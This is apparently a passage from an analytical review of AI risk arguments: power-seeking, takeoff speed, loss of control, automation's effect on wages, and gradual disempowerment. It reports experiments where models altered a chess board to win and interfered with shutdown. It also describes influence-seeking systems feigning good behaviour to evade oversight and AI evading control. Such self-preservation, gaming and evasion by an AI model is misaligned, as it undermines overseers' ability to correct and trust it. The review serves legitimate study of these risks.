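Two goals can conflict in this way even if they are compatible in principle. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but each project needs energy, and there may not be enough for the two of them.

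Thorstad's main objection is that step 3 is weaker than it looks. Power may help an agent reach its goals, but it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The takeover argument works only if agents care so little about such things that they would accept a catastrophe to gain power.

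### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give the idea a mathematical form. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns each state a number for how good it is. A state's power is, roughly, how well an agent that starts there could do on average across many possible reward functions:

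power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for s itself, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values each step compared with the one before. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average of a single random number, 1/2. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power is 9/10.

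Such averages depend on which reward functions one expects, so the main results instead consider every way of assigning any given list of rewards to the states, and count how many assignments favour each choice. Suppose an agent that cares only about the long run can shut down or settle in one of two other states, and the rewards are 1, 2 and 3. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of the six possible assignments, so the agent does best by staying on in the other four. With 99 other states and 100 different rewards, staying on is best in 99% of assignments.

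Turner and colleagues prove a general version for environments whose layout meets certain conditions. If one choice leads to a set of options that contains a copy of the options another choice leads to, at least as many reward functions favour the first choice as the second. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score.

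The theorem has no variable for how quickly the agent was developed. The discount rate involves time, but it describes how much the agent values the future. If the theorem applies to advanced AI at all, it applies equally to systems that took five years to build and those that took fifty.

Whether it does apply is less clear. Thorstad asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent might count sheep. If Dreamland has nine states in the example above and there are two places outside it, the agent does best by entering Dreamland in 9 of 11 cases. This is an easy fix unless a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland as one dull option, in which case counting states is not a good guide to what agents want.

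The vote also counts every shuffled reward function equally, whereas developers try to choose a good one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but add that it may be hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also don't prove that agents that avoid shutdown would harm people. They only conjecture that such agents would gather resources at others' expense.

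The most common objection is that the theorem describes optimal agents, which training rarely produces. Turner and colleagues concede that even superhuman trained systems are seldom optimal, but they expect the main conclusions to carry over. A later chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to trained systems. Grace thinks many useful systems could have a much weaker kind of goal-directedness. A machine built from a huge number of "if this, do that" rules might tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to get houses tidied. Even a consistent agent has little reason to take over the world unless it has long-term goals. Someone who cares only about winning a timed chess game shouldn't spend the game earning money for lessons.

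Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the convergence claim but doubts that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He argues that it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If he is right, the danger depends on how capable the systems eventually become, which is a premise about the end state.

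### A second, more capable species

Richard Ngo named the second-species argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Humans have more control over the world than any other species because intelligence lets them coordinate large societies and use advanced technology. AI systems will eventually be better than humans at the tasks that maintain this control. If those systems don't want to obey, humanity could become the second most powerful "species" on Earth. AI Impacts quotes Carlsmith's short version: "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans."

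Chimpanzees are also a good example for the slowdown test. Humans took millions of years to become dominant, and another ten million would not have helped the chimpanzees, who had no way to use the time. Their survival now depends on what humans want. The comparison supports the premise about control but not the premise about bad goals, since a dominant species might choose to look after the others.

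It is also unclear whether intelligence explains human dominance. AI Impacts notes that people may owe their position mostly to culture, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned. Grace compares a stone-age genius, who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with an average modern American, who can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, so we should not expect a system slightly smarter than one person to invent better weapons by itself.

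This objection weakens the case for a sudden takeover by one system more than the case for a gradual takeover by many. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than humans at absorbing stored knowledge and at coordinating. The standard argument, as she outlines it before objecting, includes two routes to takeover: AI might destroy humanity rapidly, or its greater intelligence might let it slowly gather power and resources until it controls the future. The gradual route doesn't need an intelligence explosion.

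### The dispute over takeoff speed

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano have long disagreed about takeoff speed. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Christiano helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises their exchanges.

Christiano expects a slow takeoff, by which he means that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Output now grows by nearly 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling it in four years would take growth of about 19% a year. His main reason for expecting a slow takeoff is that a slightly worse version of an invention usually comes first and is nearly as useful. So he argues that someone will have AI that is mediocre at improving itself before anyone has AI that is excellent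 at it.

Yudkowsky replies that small improvements can have abrupt effects. If each neutron in a nuclear reactor leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size after 10,000 rounds. At 1.001, it grows about 22,000-fold. He also points out that chimpanzee and human brains differ little, yet only humans built spaceships. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology, whereas companies will optimise AI for usefulness all along and will find any easy gains early.

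Much of this disagreement is about how much warning people would get. In a slow takeoff, they see the economy changing, test weaker systems and have time to bring in governments. In a fast one, they have to prepare without that evidence, and there may be nobody able to check whoever builds the first such system. Yudkowsky doubts that even gradual progress would give much warning, since regulation could keep useful AI out of the economy and a deceptive system could hide how capable it is.

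Even a "slow" takeoff could take only a few years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports Tom Davidson's prediction that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He predicts clearly superhuman systems within another year.

Recent progress hasn't settled the matter. METR's finding that AI research is accelerating fits a takeoff of either kind. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* records that in 2021 Yudkowsky was already willing to accept that AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, so AI's recent successes in mathematics count little against his view. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that effective computing power is growing about tenfold a year, with factors of 1.5 from better chips, 2.5 from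 more spending and 3 from better algorithms. It treats a sustained runaway as a strong assumption because real systems usually meet limits first, though nobody knows where those limits lie. It suggests that a series of large changes may be more likely than a single leap.

Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual change, gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky's argument does not rest entirely on speed. He said that everyone would still die even if output doubled over four years first.

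Part of the "one chance" premise also holds in a slow takeoff. People could practise on many weaker systems, but a system that would lose a conflict has a reason to behave well whatever its goals. The first system that could win lacks that reason, so tests on the weaker systems may not show how it will behave, however slow the takeoff.

### Losing control without a fast takeoff

Christiano's own account of how things could go wrong, *What failure looks like* (2019), has two parts, and neither needs a fast takeoff. In one, which he calls "going out with a whimper", AI makes people much better at pursuing what they can measure, such as reported crime, than what they want, such as less crime. Human judgment gradually loses its influence over where society is heading.

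The other part is closer to a takeover. Developers train a system by trying out many variations and keeping those that score well. Some of these may try to increase their own influence, and they would score well because doing good work is an effective way to gain influence. They are also hard to filter out, because if developers favour systems that seem well-behaved, seeming well-behaved becomes the best strategy for a system seeking influence. Any defence depends on the defenders understanding more than the systems they are checking, and once the systems reach some level of ability, people no longer do.

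Meanwhile, society comes to depend on automated companies, police forces and armies. Now and then a system fails badly and people fix the problem. If they are good at catching small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would prompt them to do something expensive. Eventually society could no longer recover if many systems failed together. From then on, influence-seeking systems have less reason to cooperate, and a war or a large cyberattack could set off a chain of failures that leaves them in control.

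Christiano writes that fast progress makes all of this worse, but that he would be worried even with several years to respond. In the slowdown test, dependence on automation grows at a tenth of the speed, but training still rewards the same behaviour, so society reaches the same point later. Stopping all change at that point would not help either, because the influence-seeking systems would still be there. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees, they eventually can't reverse it, because almost all the "people" doing anything in the world would be AIs opposed to the reversal.

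A slowdown could still change the outcome if someone used the time to learn how to recognise influence-seeking systems. Whether anyone can learn to do this is perhaps the most important open question here, and the pace of AI is little evidence either way.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define a gap as what AI systems can do minus what developers, governments and other institutions can control. The gap widens if ability grows faster than control, but how fast it widens is a separate question from how large it is. It may still be small enough to be safe while it is widening, or already be unsafe after it has stopped. Neither ability nor control has an agreed unit, so the formula can't show how close the danger is.

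### What current models do

If instrumental convergence applies to trained systems, weak versions of it might already be visible. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two often-cited experiments. In one, AI agents played chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and occasionally altered the board in their own favour, especially when told they could not win by normal play. In the other, models received a request to shut down while working through a series of maths problems. Some interfered with the shutdown, sometimes despite an explicit instruction not to.

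The chess result is closer to cheating than to power-seeking. The agents had been told to win and found an illegitimate way to do it. Thorstad describes a simpler system that did much the same. It was rewarded when no dry tomatoes were visible, and it earned the reward by putting a bucket over its head. Such cases support the premise that systems may pursue something other than what people intended, but they are weaker evidence that systems seek power for later use.

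Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tested for instrumental behaviour more directly. They gave AI agents realistic computer tasks in which breaking an instruction could be useful, for example for self-preservation. They kept the stakes low so that the models would be less likely to suspect a test or play a role. The tasks came in eight variants that differed in, among other things, whether anyone was monitoring the agent, how clear the instructions were and whether an honest route was available. After adjustments, they counted instrumental behaviour in 86 of 1,680 samples, or 5.1%.

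So the behaviour exists but is uncommon, at least in these tasks. The researchers chose the situations, so the figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. It also can't show why the agents did it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) makes this point about a different test, in which one model scores another's answers for reasoning about things like avoiding shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. A high score does not establish that the model being scored has a matching goal, or that it would behave the same way elsewhere.

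Thorstad is encouraged by how well language models understand morality. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it answered no, for sensible reasons. But a model's answers in conversation are weak evidence of how it acts as an agent with a task to finish.

The larger difficulty is that current models have no realistic chance of taking over. If Tarsney is right that convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, then the 5.1% figure from small tasks is weak evidence either way about systems that do have such a chance.

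### Chances to intervene

A common reply to the takeover argument is that people would have many opportunities to stop a takeover. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this reply from public statements by its supporters. According to this reply, before a superintelligent system could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy and perhaps give it access to weapons. Each step is a checkpoint at which they could decide differently, and they could also switch the system off.

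Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion would expect and prepare for attempts to shut it down, and it might not need anyone's permission to obtain resources. They see more promise in not building such a system, but people would have to recognise the danger beforehand and agree to stop. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in an open letter, and no leading AI company joined.

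Their criticism of the later checkpoints assumes that the system is already superintelligent. In a slow takeoff, systems would for years be capable and somewhat dangerous but still depend on people for electricity and chips. Checkpoints could work well during that period. The reply is therefore a reasonable answer to the premises that warnings come too late and that one system suddenly leaves all the others behind.

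Checkpoints alone do not answer the argument from instrumental convergence. People might stop at every checkpoint, look carefully and find nothing wrong, or find a problem they don't know how to fix. If they then continue, they end up with the same systems and the same incentives, so a checkpoint is useful only if people have a better option than continuing.

The psychologist Steven Pinker's version is different, although Swoboda and colleagues group it with the others. His advice about an all-powerful, malevolent computer is not to build one. Following that advice would remove the first premise in the table, so it addresses the end state. It is also much more demanding than a pause, because people would have to keep to it for as long as anyone can build such a system.

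### Measures for each premise

Time and testing address the premises about speed. Developers can release systems in stages, study each one before building the next and agree in advance which results would make them stop. A fast takeoff leaves little time for this, so spreading the same progress over more years would help. Governments can also try to keep any single developer from getting far ahead, which would make it harder for one system to overpower the rest. This would help less in Christiano's scenario, where many systems fail together.

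To address the end-state premises, people need alignment methods that keep working as systems become more capable. A method that depends on people checking a system's work will fail once they can't follow the work. Automated checkers could replace human reviewers, but Christiano warns that developers would train the checkers under the same pressures as the systems being checked. Anyone who relies on automated checkers has to explain why the checkers' own goals are sound.

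If no such method is available, the alternative is to avoid building the dangerous kind of system. This need not mean giving up advanced AI. Grace suggests that people with capable tools might do most large, important tasks, such as advanced science, about as well as independent agents would. Developers could also favour systems with short-term or narrow goals, which would gain little from controlling the world. Performance would suffer on tasks where agents have an advantage, such as reacting quickly to a changing situation. These include many of the tasks that companies and armies most want to automate.

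## Job loss and falling wages

Even without having the wrong goals, AI systems could leave many people worse off by doing their jobs at a lower cost. The speed-dependent argument is that AI takes over tasks faster than workers can retrain, change occupation or move to another region, so many of them lose income for years even though good jobs exist elsewhere. The end-state argument is that AI eventually does nearly everything people can do, so human labour permanently loses most of its value and displaced workers have no better jobs to move to.

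### Workers who cannot move fast enough

*Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) models the first argument by treating the economy as a group of islands, each with its own kind of work. A new technology arrives on some islands and does the work there ever more cheaply, which lowers wages. Wages on the other islands rise because the economy becomes more productive. Workers leave the affected islands at a constant rate, which represents the time it takes to find another job or learn new skills. In the long run everyone earns more than before, but people still waiting to leave earn less.

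This rate of leaving corresponds to m, the rate of adjustment in the lag model, and has been estimated for workers. By 2007, the wages of Americans who held routine jobs in 1985, such as clerks and machine operators, had grown 16% less than those of comparable workers. Lehr and Restrepo reproduce that figure with a leaving rate of only 2.7% a year. Retirement adds about 2 percentage points, since new workers start on unaffected islands. At the combined rate of 4.7% a year, half of the original group is still there after 15 years.

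Suppose AI takes over 30% of all jobs at a steady pace and workers move on at that rate. If the change takes three years, about 28% of the workforce is still stuck in affected jobs at the end. The figure is 16% if the change takes thirty years and 2% if it takes three hundred. Slower change helps, but workers move so slowly that a tenfold slowdown can still leave more than half as many of them stuck.

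A government can slow the use of a technology by taxing it. A small tax supports the wages of people who badly need the money. It reduces output only slightly, because the machines it discourages were barely cheaper than the workers they would have replaced. The lost output grows as the tax rises, so there is a best rate, which is higher when many workers are stuck in the affected jobs, when their spending has fallen sharply and when the machines strongly depress their pay. The best rate falls to zero as workers leave those jobs. If the tax also makes them less keen to leave, the government should phase it out sooner.

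*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In the 2020 version of their model, people choose between routine and non-routine work before they start their careers and cannot switch later. The government wants to help routine workers, but it can see only incomes, not occupations. If it treats low earners too generously, skilled workers can work fewer hours, earn the same low income and get the same treatment. A robot tax narrows the wage gap and makes this less tempting, so the government can give routine workers more.

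This reason for the tax holds only while people who chose their occupation before automation are still working. Younger people can choose differently, and generous support for routine work would discourage them from learning other skills. The government has to commit to ending the tax, because it would always be tempted to bring it back.

| What the government taxes | Best rate at first | Later |
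|---|---|---|
| Automation of routine jobs in the US (Lehr and Restrepo) | 7.5–10% in 1985–1995 | Down to 1% by 2020 with the fastest phase-out |
| Chinese imports to the US (Lehr and Restrepo) | 5–10% in 1991–2000 | Down to 1% by 2005 with the fastest phase-out |
| Robots in the US (Rebelo and colleagues) | 5.1% in the decade from 2018 | 2.2% from 2028, 0.6% from 2038, then zero |

Lehr and Restrepo estimate that automation cut the income of affected routine workers by 12% between 1985 and 2000, and that their income recovered by 2025. Over the whole period these workers' welfare fell by 1–3%, a loss the best tax would have prevented. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that firms automate faster than is efficient, even setting aside any wish to help the workers who lose. Displaced workers can't borrow enough to get through the years of adjustment, and firms ignore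 this when they decide how fast to automate.

These results apply to slowing the use of machines, not their invention. Lehr and Restrepo found no gain from slower technical progress in either American case, even without a tax. Slower progress makes every machine less productive and raises no revenue. They expect faster progress to raise welfare without any policy when workers move to other work quickly, affected and unaffected people can spend similar amounts, and the technology improves slowly at first. AI might meet none of these conditions, so findings from two decades of office software and industrial robots may not apply to it. Still, anyone who wants to slow AI research to help displaced workers has to explain why taxing the use of AI wouldn't be better.

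### Whether human tasks run out

Both models assume that machines will remain unable to do some work. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) examine what happens if AI can eventually do every task people can, which is known as artificial general intelligence (AGI). They divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by complexity, for example by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level keeps rising. The tasks complement each other, so an economy with plenty of one kind still needs the others.

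Wages stay high as long as labour is scarcer than capital, which here means machines and equipment. The condition is

capital per worker > share of tasks machines can do / share only people can do

With one unit of capital per worker, labour stops being scarce once machines can do half of all tasks; with ten units, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. After that, people compete with machines for the same tasks and earn only what a machine would. In one example with ten units of capital, total wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks. Wages then fall by about 85%, starting when machines can do around 83% of tasks.

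More capital raises the threshold, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. Its ability to do so depends on whether the complexity of the tasks people can do has an upper limit.

If the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit, machines eventually pass it. The share of tasks that only people can do then falls to zero, and no amount of saving can keep labour scarce. Korinek and Suh simulate reaching full automation in five years and in twenty. Wages collapse after about three years in the fast case. In the slow case they collapse later, but still before automation is complete. This is an end-state argument because a slower pace only postpones the collapse, and wages stay low after automation has finished.

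If there is no upper limit on how difficult tasks can be, some always remain for people, and the effect on wages depends on the speed of automation. In Korinek and Suh's illustrative economy, capital grows by 18% a year in the long run. Wages collapse and stay low if automation removes more than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year, but grow by 4% a year indefinitely if it removes 2%. In another simulation, a burst of automation leaves a long tail of difficult tasks. Wages collapse at first but begin to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up.

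Nobody knows which case applies. A human brain has finite computing capacity, which suggests that the supply of human tasks is limited. But people might keep some tasks for themselves even when machines could do them, and Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges. That would have the same effect as an unlimited supply, provided people kept doing so as the machines became clearly better. Even an unlimited supply might not be enough. If production also needs something fixed, such as land or minerals, investment eventually stalls and automation outpaces it anyway. AI that speeds up research, however, could make everything more productive, which would raise wages even after labour was no longer scarce.

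### A shrinking share of a growing income

Labour's share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy with AGI and ever more computing power, and shows that labour's share can fall to almost nothing while wages hold up. He separates bottleneck work, without which growth would stall, from supplementary work. Producing energy might be bottleneck work, and live theatre might be supplementary. In his model, machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. A worker then earns at most the value of the computing power needed to replace them.

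That value stays roughly constant while computing power grows. If people contribute the equivalent of 10 units and computers 90, labour's share is 10%. Once computers contribute 990 units, labour's share falls to 1%, although nobody's wage has fallen.

Restrepo proves that total wages end up higher than before AGI, because otherwise workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because the two results start from different baselines. Restrepo compares the future with an economy that has no computing power at all. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage after full automation equals the wage with no automation, and the collapse is from a peak in between. Workers today already benefit from a lot of machinery, so their wages could still fall. The proof also assumes that people and computing power are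 the only scarce resources. If land and energy were scarce too, a zone without AGI would have to compete for them and might produce less than workers used to. The proof covers only total wages, which can rise while some workers' wages fall.

Several replies dispute the claim that labour's share will approach zero. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) notes that machines often need far more computing power for movement and perception than for mathematics. It argues that if automating essential physical work takes enough computing power, people will keep doing that work for a long time, and forever if computing power has an upper limit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will remain necessary for checking what AI agents produce. This reply is weaker if AI learns to check work as reliably as people do.

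A different reply is that customers will pay for human work because a human does it. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) gives an example in which machine-made goods can add at most 10 units to a person's wellbeing and human-made goods at most 1. Once machine-made goods are plentiful, an extra one adds almost nothing, so people spend nearly all their money on human work and labour's share of income rises towards 100%.

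The essay nevertheless concludes that this probably won't happen. Other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches, and some people will never have enough of what machines can provide, such as extra years of life. Countries at war might keep buying machine-made weapons without limit, because each needs more than its enemy. Human performances also take up time that people could spend on better entertainment. Total wages in American arts, entertainment and recreation would also start from a low base, less than 0.6% of national output.

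### Evidence from wages and labour's share

According to *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026), labour's share of income in the United States fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Today's language models didn't cause that decline, which came before ChatGPT. The study estimates that further automation would raise average wages while reducing labour's share, though inequality could grow and pay could fall in some sectors.

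*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) explains how AI can raise wages while reducing labour's share of income. The outcome depends on how easily AI can replace labour, measured by the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage change in the ratio of AI to labour that firms use when their relative price changes by 1%. In the model, more AI lowers labour's share if the elasticity is above 1, but it lowers wages only if the elasticity is above about 3. Between these values, it raises wages.

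A fall in labor's share of income is poor evidence for the speed argument over the end-state argument, or the reverse, because it would happen both while machines replaced routine workers who later found good jobs and on the way to full automation. Rising wages and stable employment don't rule out the end-state argument either. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages rise before they collapse, and *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) describes an economy in which unemployment rises slowly as AI improves and then suddenly jumps.

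Better evidence would come from following the same people for years after AI takes over their tasks. If the problem is speed, those who change occupation should eventually earn about as much as similar workers whom AI never displaced. If labour is losing its value in general, their new jobs will start to pay less as well. Young people who chose their training after the change are another useful group, since they have no outdated skills to replace. Low pay for them across most occupations would suggest that the problem is the end state.

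Researchers could also check whether wages recover in industries where automation has levelled off, and whether pay in many different jobs has begun to follow the cost of the computing power that could do the same work, as Restrepo's model predicts. Even good data might not show early on which argument is right, because the two predict much the same thing until few human tasks are left.

### Remedies for each problem

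For workers who need time, governments can offer retraining and wage insurance, which pays part of the difference between an old wage and a lower new one. They can also tax automation temporarily. If they could identify exactly who had lost out, they could pay those people instead of taxing automation, but this is difficult in practice. The US programme for workers displaced by trade included retraining and wage insurance, yet Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that it paid out less than one extra cent for each dollar of lost earnings. This failure to reach people is their main argument for the tax, which helps everyone still in the affected jobs without anyone having to apply.

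None of these measures would work if labour lost its value for good. A clerk who retrains as an accountant gains only a few years if AI takes over accounting next. Nearly every worker would claim wage insurance, while the payroll that normally funds it shrank. A temporary tax would end before the problem did. Rebelo and colleagues phase out their tax because younger people can choose other work, but under full automation there would be no other work to choose.

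A permanent limit on automation could keep wages up. Korinek and Suh simulate a limit that starts after year 14 of their twenty-year scenario, and wages grow instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first, but eventually the economy gives up almost all of what it could have produced. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) makes a separate case for taxing automation. Firms lose customers when they cut jobs, but with ten equal firms, each bears only a tenth of the lost sales it causes, so all of them automate too much. A tax can correct this, but it doesn't give people an income once machines do all the work.

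Sharing the income from machines would address the end state without giving up the output. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns. *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation* finds that the best long-run policy taxes capital more heavily than labour and gives the difference to workers. Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that under full automation a steeply progressive worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. Broader ownership is hard to achieve while leading AI companies are private, because ordinary pension savers can't buy their shares directly. People who live on redistributed income would also depend on whoever controls the payments, having lost the bargaining power their work gave them.

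Measures that share out capital income are badly suited to a temporary disruption. Suppose a public fund owns a tenth of all capital and pays everyone an equal dividend. If average income is 100 and capital earns 40% of it, each person receives 4. A routine worker who has lost 12 is still 8 short, while a neighbour who has lost nothing also receives 4. If full automation later raises average income to 500 and capital earns 95% of it, the same fund pays each person 47.5.

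## Gradual loss of human influence over institutions

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a government that pays its citizens an income from machines could slowly lose its reasons to keep paying. Their argument doesn't require a sudden jump in AI ability, or an AI system that deceives anyone or seizes power. In it, people hand over one job after another to AI because each handover is worthwhile, until they have little say in how society runs.

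The argument makes six claims, which 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from a careers organisation, restates roughly as follows:

1. Large social systems, such as economies and governments, serve human interests tolerably well.
2. Voting, consumer demand and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought all help to keep them that way.
3. Systems that rely less on people and more on AI will serve human interests less well.
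4. AI may outcompete people partly because it pursues the aims it is given more ruthlessly, which makes the problem worse.
5. If one system stops serving people, others become more likely to follow.
6. Humanity could therefore lose its influence, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

The argument depends mostly on the second and third claims. People control systems deliberately by voting and buying, but they also have influence because others need them. An employer who mistreats skilled staff loses them to a competitor, and a ruler who lets farmers starve has no harvest. These pressures work even on employers and rulers who are not kind. Culture has depended on people too, since a way of life that ruined its followers would tend to die out with them. If machines can do the work, people may keep the deliberate controls, but they will lose the influence that came from being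 needed.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay on the EA Forum, criticises the first claim. It cites a study by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page of 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002. When most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, they generally lost. The study doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument requires only that institutions have some alignment with human interests that AI could erode. But it does suggest that people would start with less power to resist than the first claim implies.

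### Handing decisions to better decision-makers

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* is older and simpler, but reaches much the same conclusion. In its scenario, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, and people then give them most decisions where competence matters. The systems can also take over decisions that nobody gave them, because they are good at manipulating situations. Humans lose control of the future, which turns out badly by human standards.

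This combines two processes that *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems because of competition or trust, and the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. In active loss of control, AI systems evade or oppose oversight. The argument made by Kulveit and colleagues requires only passive loss of control.

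*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how passive loss might happen through a series of small, sensible decisions that each save time or money. A company that keeps human managers falls behind, so it replaces them with AI systems. After some years, its staff no longer have the skills to take back the work, and switching the systems off would be as disruptive as switching off a power grid.

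AI Impacts' main counterargument is that people already own software far superior to them at particular tasks, and it hasn't disempowered them. A driver who uses a navigation app to find a route, for example, still chooses the destination. The comparison is reassuring as long as people do the rest of the work, including deciding what the software is for and checking whether it worked. It is less reassuring for a company in which AI does those things too.

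The last step has the same gap as the argument from speed, since whatever replaces human choice might still produce a good future. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it would, which is that the systems making the decisions would no longer need people.

### From wage taxes to political representation

Their mechanism is easiest to follow in public finance. A government that lives mainly on taxes from wages has a practical reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and willing to work. If AI takes over most work, this reason weakens in stages:

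1. Wages become a smaller share of national income, and therefore of tax revenue.
2. The government raises more of its money from companies that own or run AI.
3. Schools and hospitals no longer pay for themselves through later taxes, while power stations and data centres do.
4. Strikes and emigration cost the government little.
5. When citizens and AI companies want different things, officials risk more by siding with the citizens.

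For example, suppose a government collects 100 units a year, 70 of them from wages. If a tenth of workers strike for the whole year, the government loses 7% of its revenue. AI then raises total revenue to 1,400 while taxes on wages stay at 70. The same strike would now cost the government 0.5% of its revenue. Nobody's pay has fallen in this example, so the argument depends only on labour's share of income shrinking.

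Governments also need soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse orders. Automating those jobs would weaken citizens' influence over the government even if tax revenue still came from wages.

Countries that depend on oil revenue are the nearest thing to a test. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI models, compares a future state funded by AI with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It claims that most of their citizens live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Both are high-income countries where the state provides jobs and services but citizens have little political power. Norway also earns a lot from oil, but it was a democracy long before it found any and has remained one, so institutions can evidently outlast the incentives that helped create them. However, the Norwegian government still depends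 on its people for most other work, so its example doesn't show what would happen if it no longer needed them for anything.

Political influence does not closely follow tax payments. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) points out that those with the most influence often pay less than their fair share. Pensioners pay little tax on wages, yet politicians compete for their votes. Reliance on taxes therefore gives governments a weaker reason to listen to citizens than it might seem, and whether they stop listening depends on how strong their other reasons are.

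### How loss in one system weakens the others

People often use one system to correct another, as when they pass labour laws to restrain employers or rely on newspapers to expose corrupt officials. The fifth claim is that such corrections fail when several systems weaken together. Companies that run on AI can spend more on lobbying as their share of the economy grows. AI-made news and entertainment influence how people vote and what they see as a problem. A government that answers less to voters is then less likely to tax or regulate the companies.

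How much influence people lose depends on how strongly institutions affect each other. Suppose people start with 100 points of influence over the economy and 100 over government. AI directly takes away 10 points in each, and people also lose half as many points in each as they lose in the other. The total loss in each is then 20 points, because 20 = 10 + (0.5 × 20). If the fraction is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the total loss in each is 100 points, and people have no influence left. Nobody knows the real fraction, and influence has no agreed unit. But strong links could turn a modest direct loss into a total one, whether it happens quickly or slowly.

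### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people have a shrinking share of wealth and influence, though they may live better than before. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meet even their basic needs.

A state might provide its citizens with excellent services but give them no way to change its policies. Their disempowerment would become absolute if that state stopped protecting them, or if AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy.

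It is debatable whether relative disempowerment alone would be a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours notes that some versions could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under benevolent AI, and that humanity might choose such a future. The danger is that people give up control unintentionally, in a way few of them would endorse, and then depend on the goodwill of whoever or whatever makes the decisions. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that any judgment about disempowerment also involves values, because people disagree about which forms of influence matter and whose interests should count.

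### Whether the argument needs speed

The core of the argument passes both the slowdown test and the end-state test. If AI took ten times as long to replace human labour, companies would still save money by using it, and governments would still end up needing their citizens less. Once change had stopped, people would have unlimited time to adjust, but adjusting would not make their work needed again. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz writes that a solution would require an equilibrium in which people keep effective control even though AI is more capable than they are in essentially all domains, by a growing margin.

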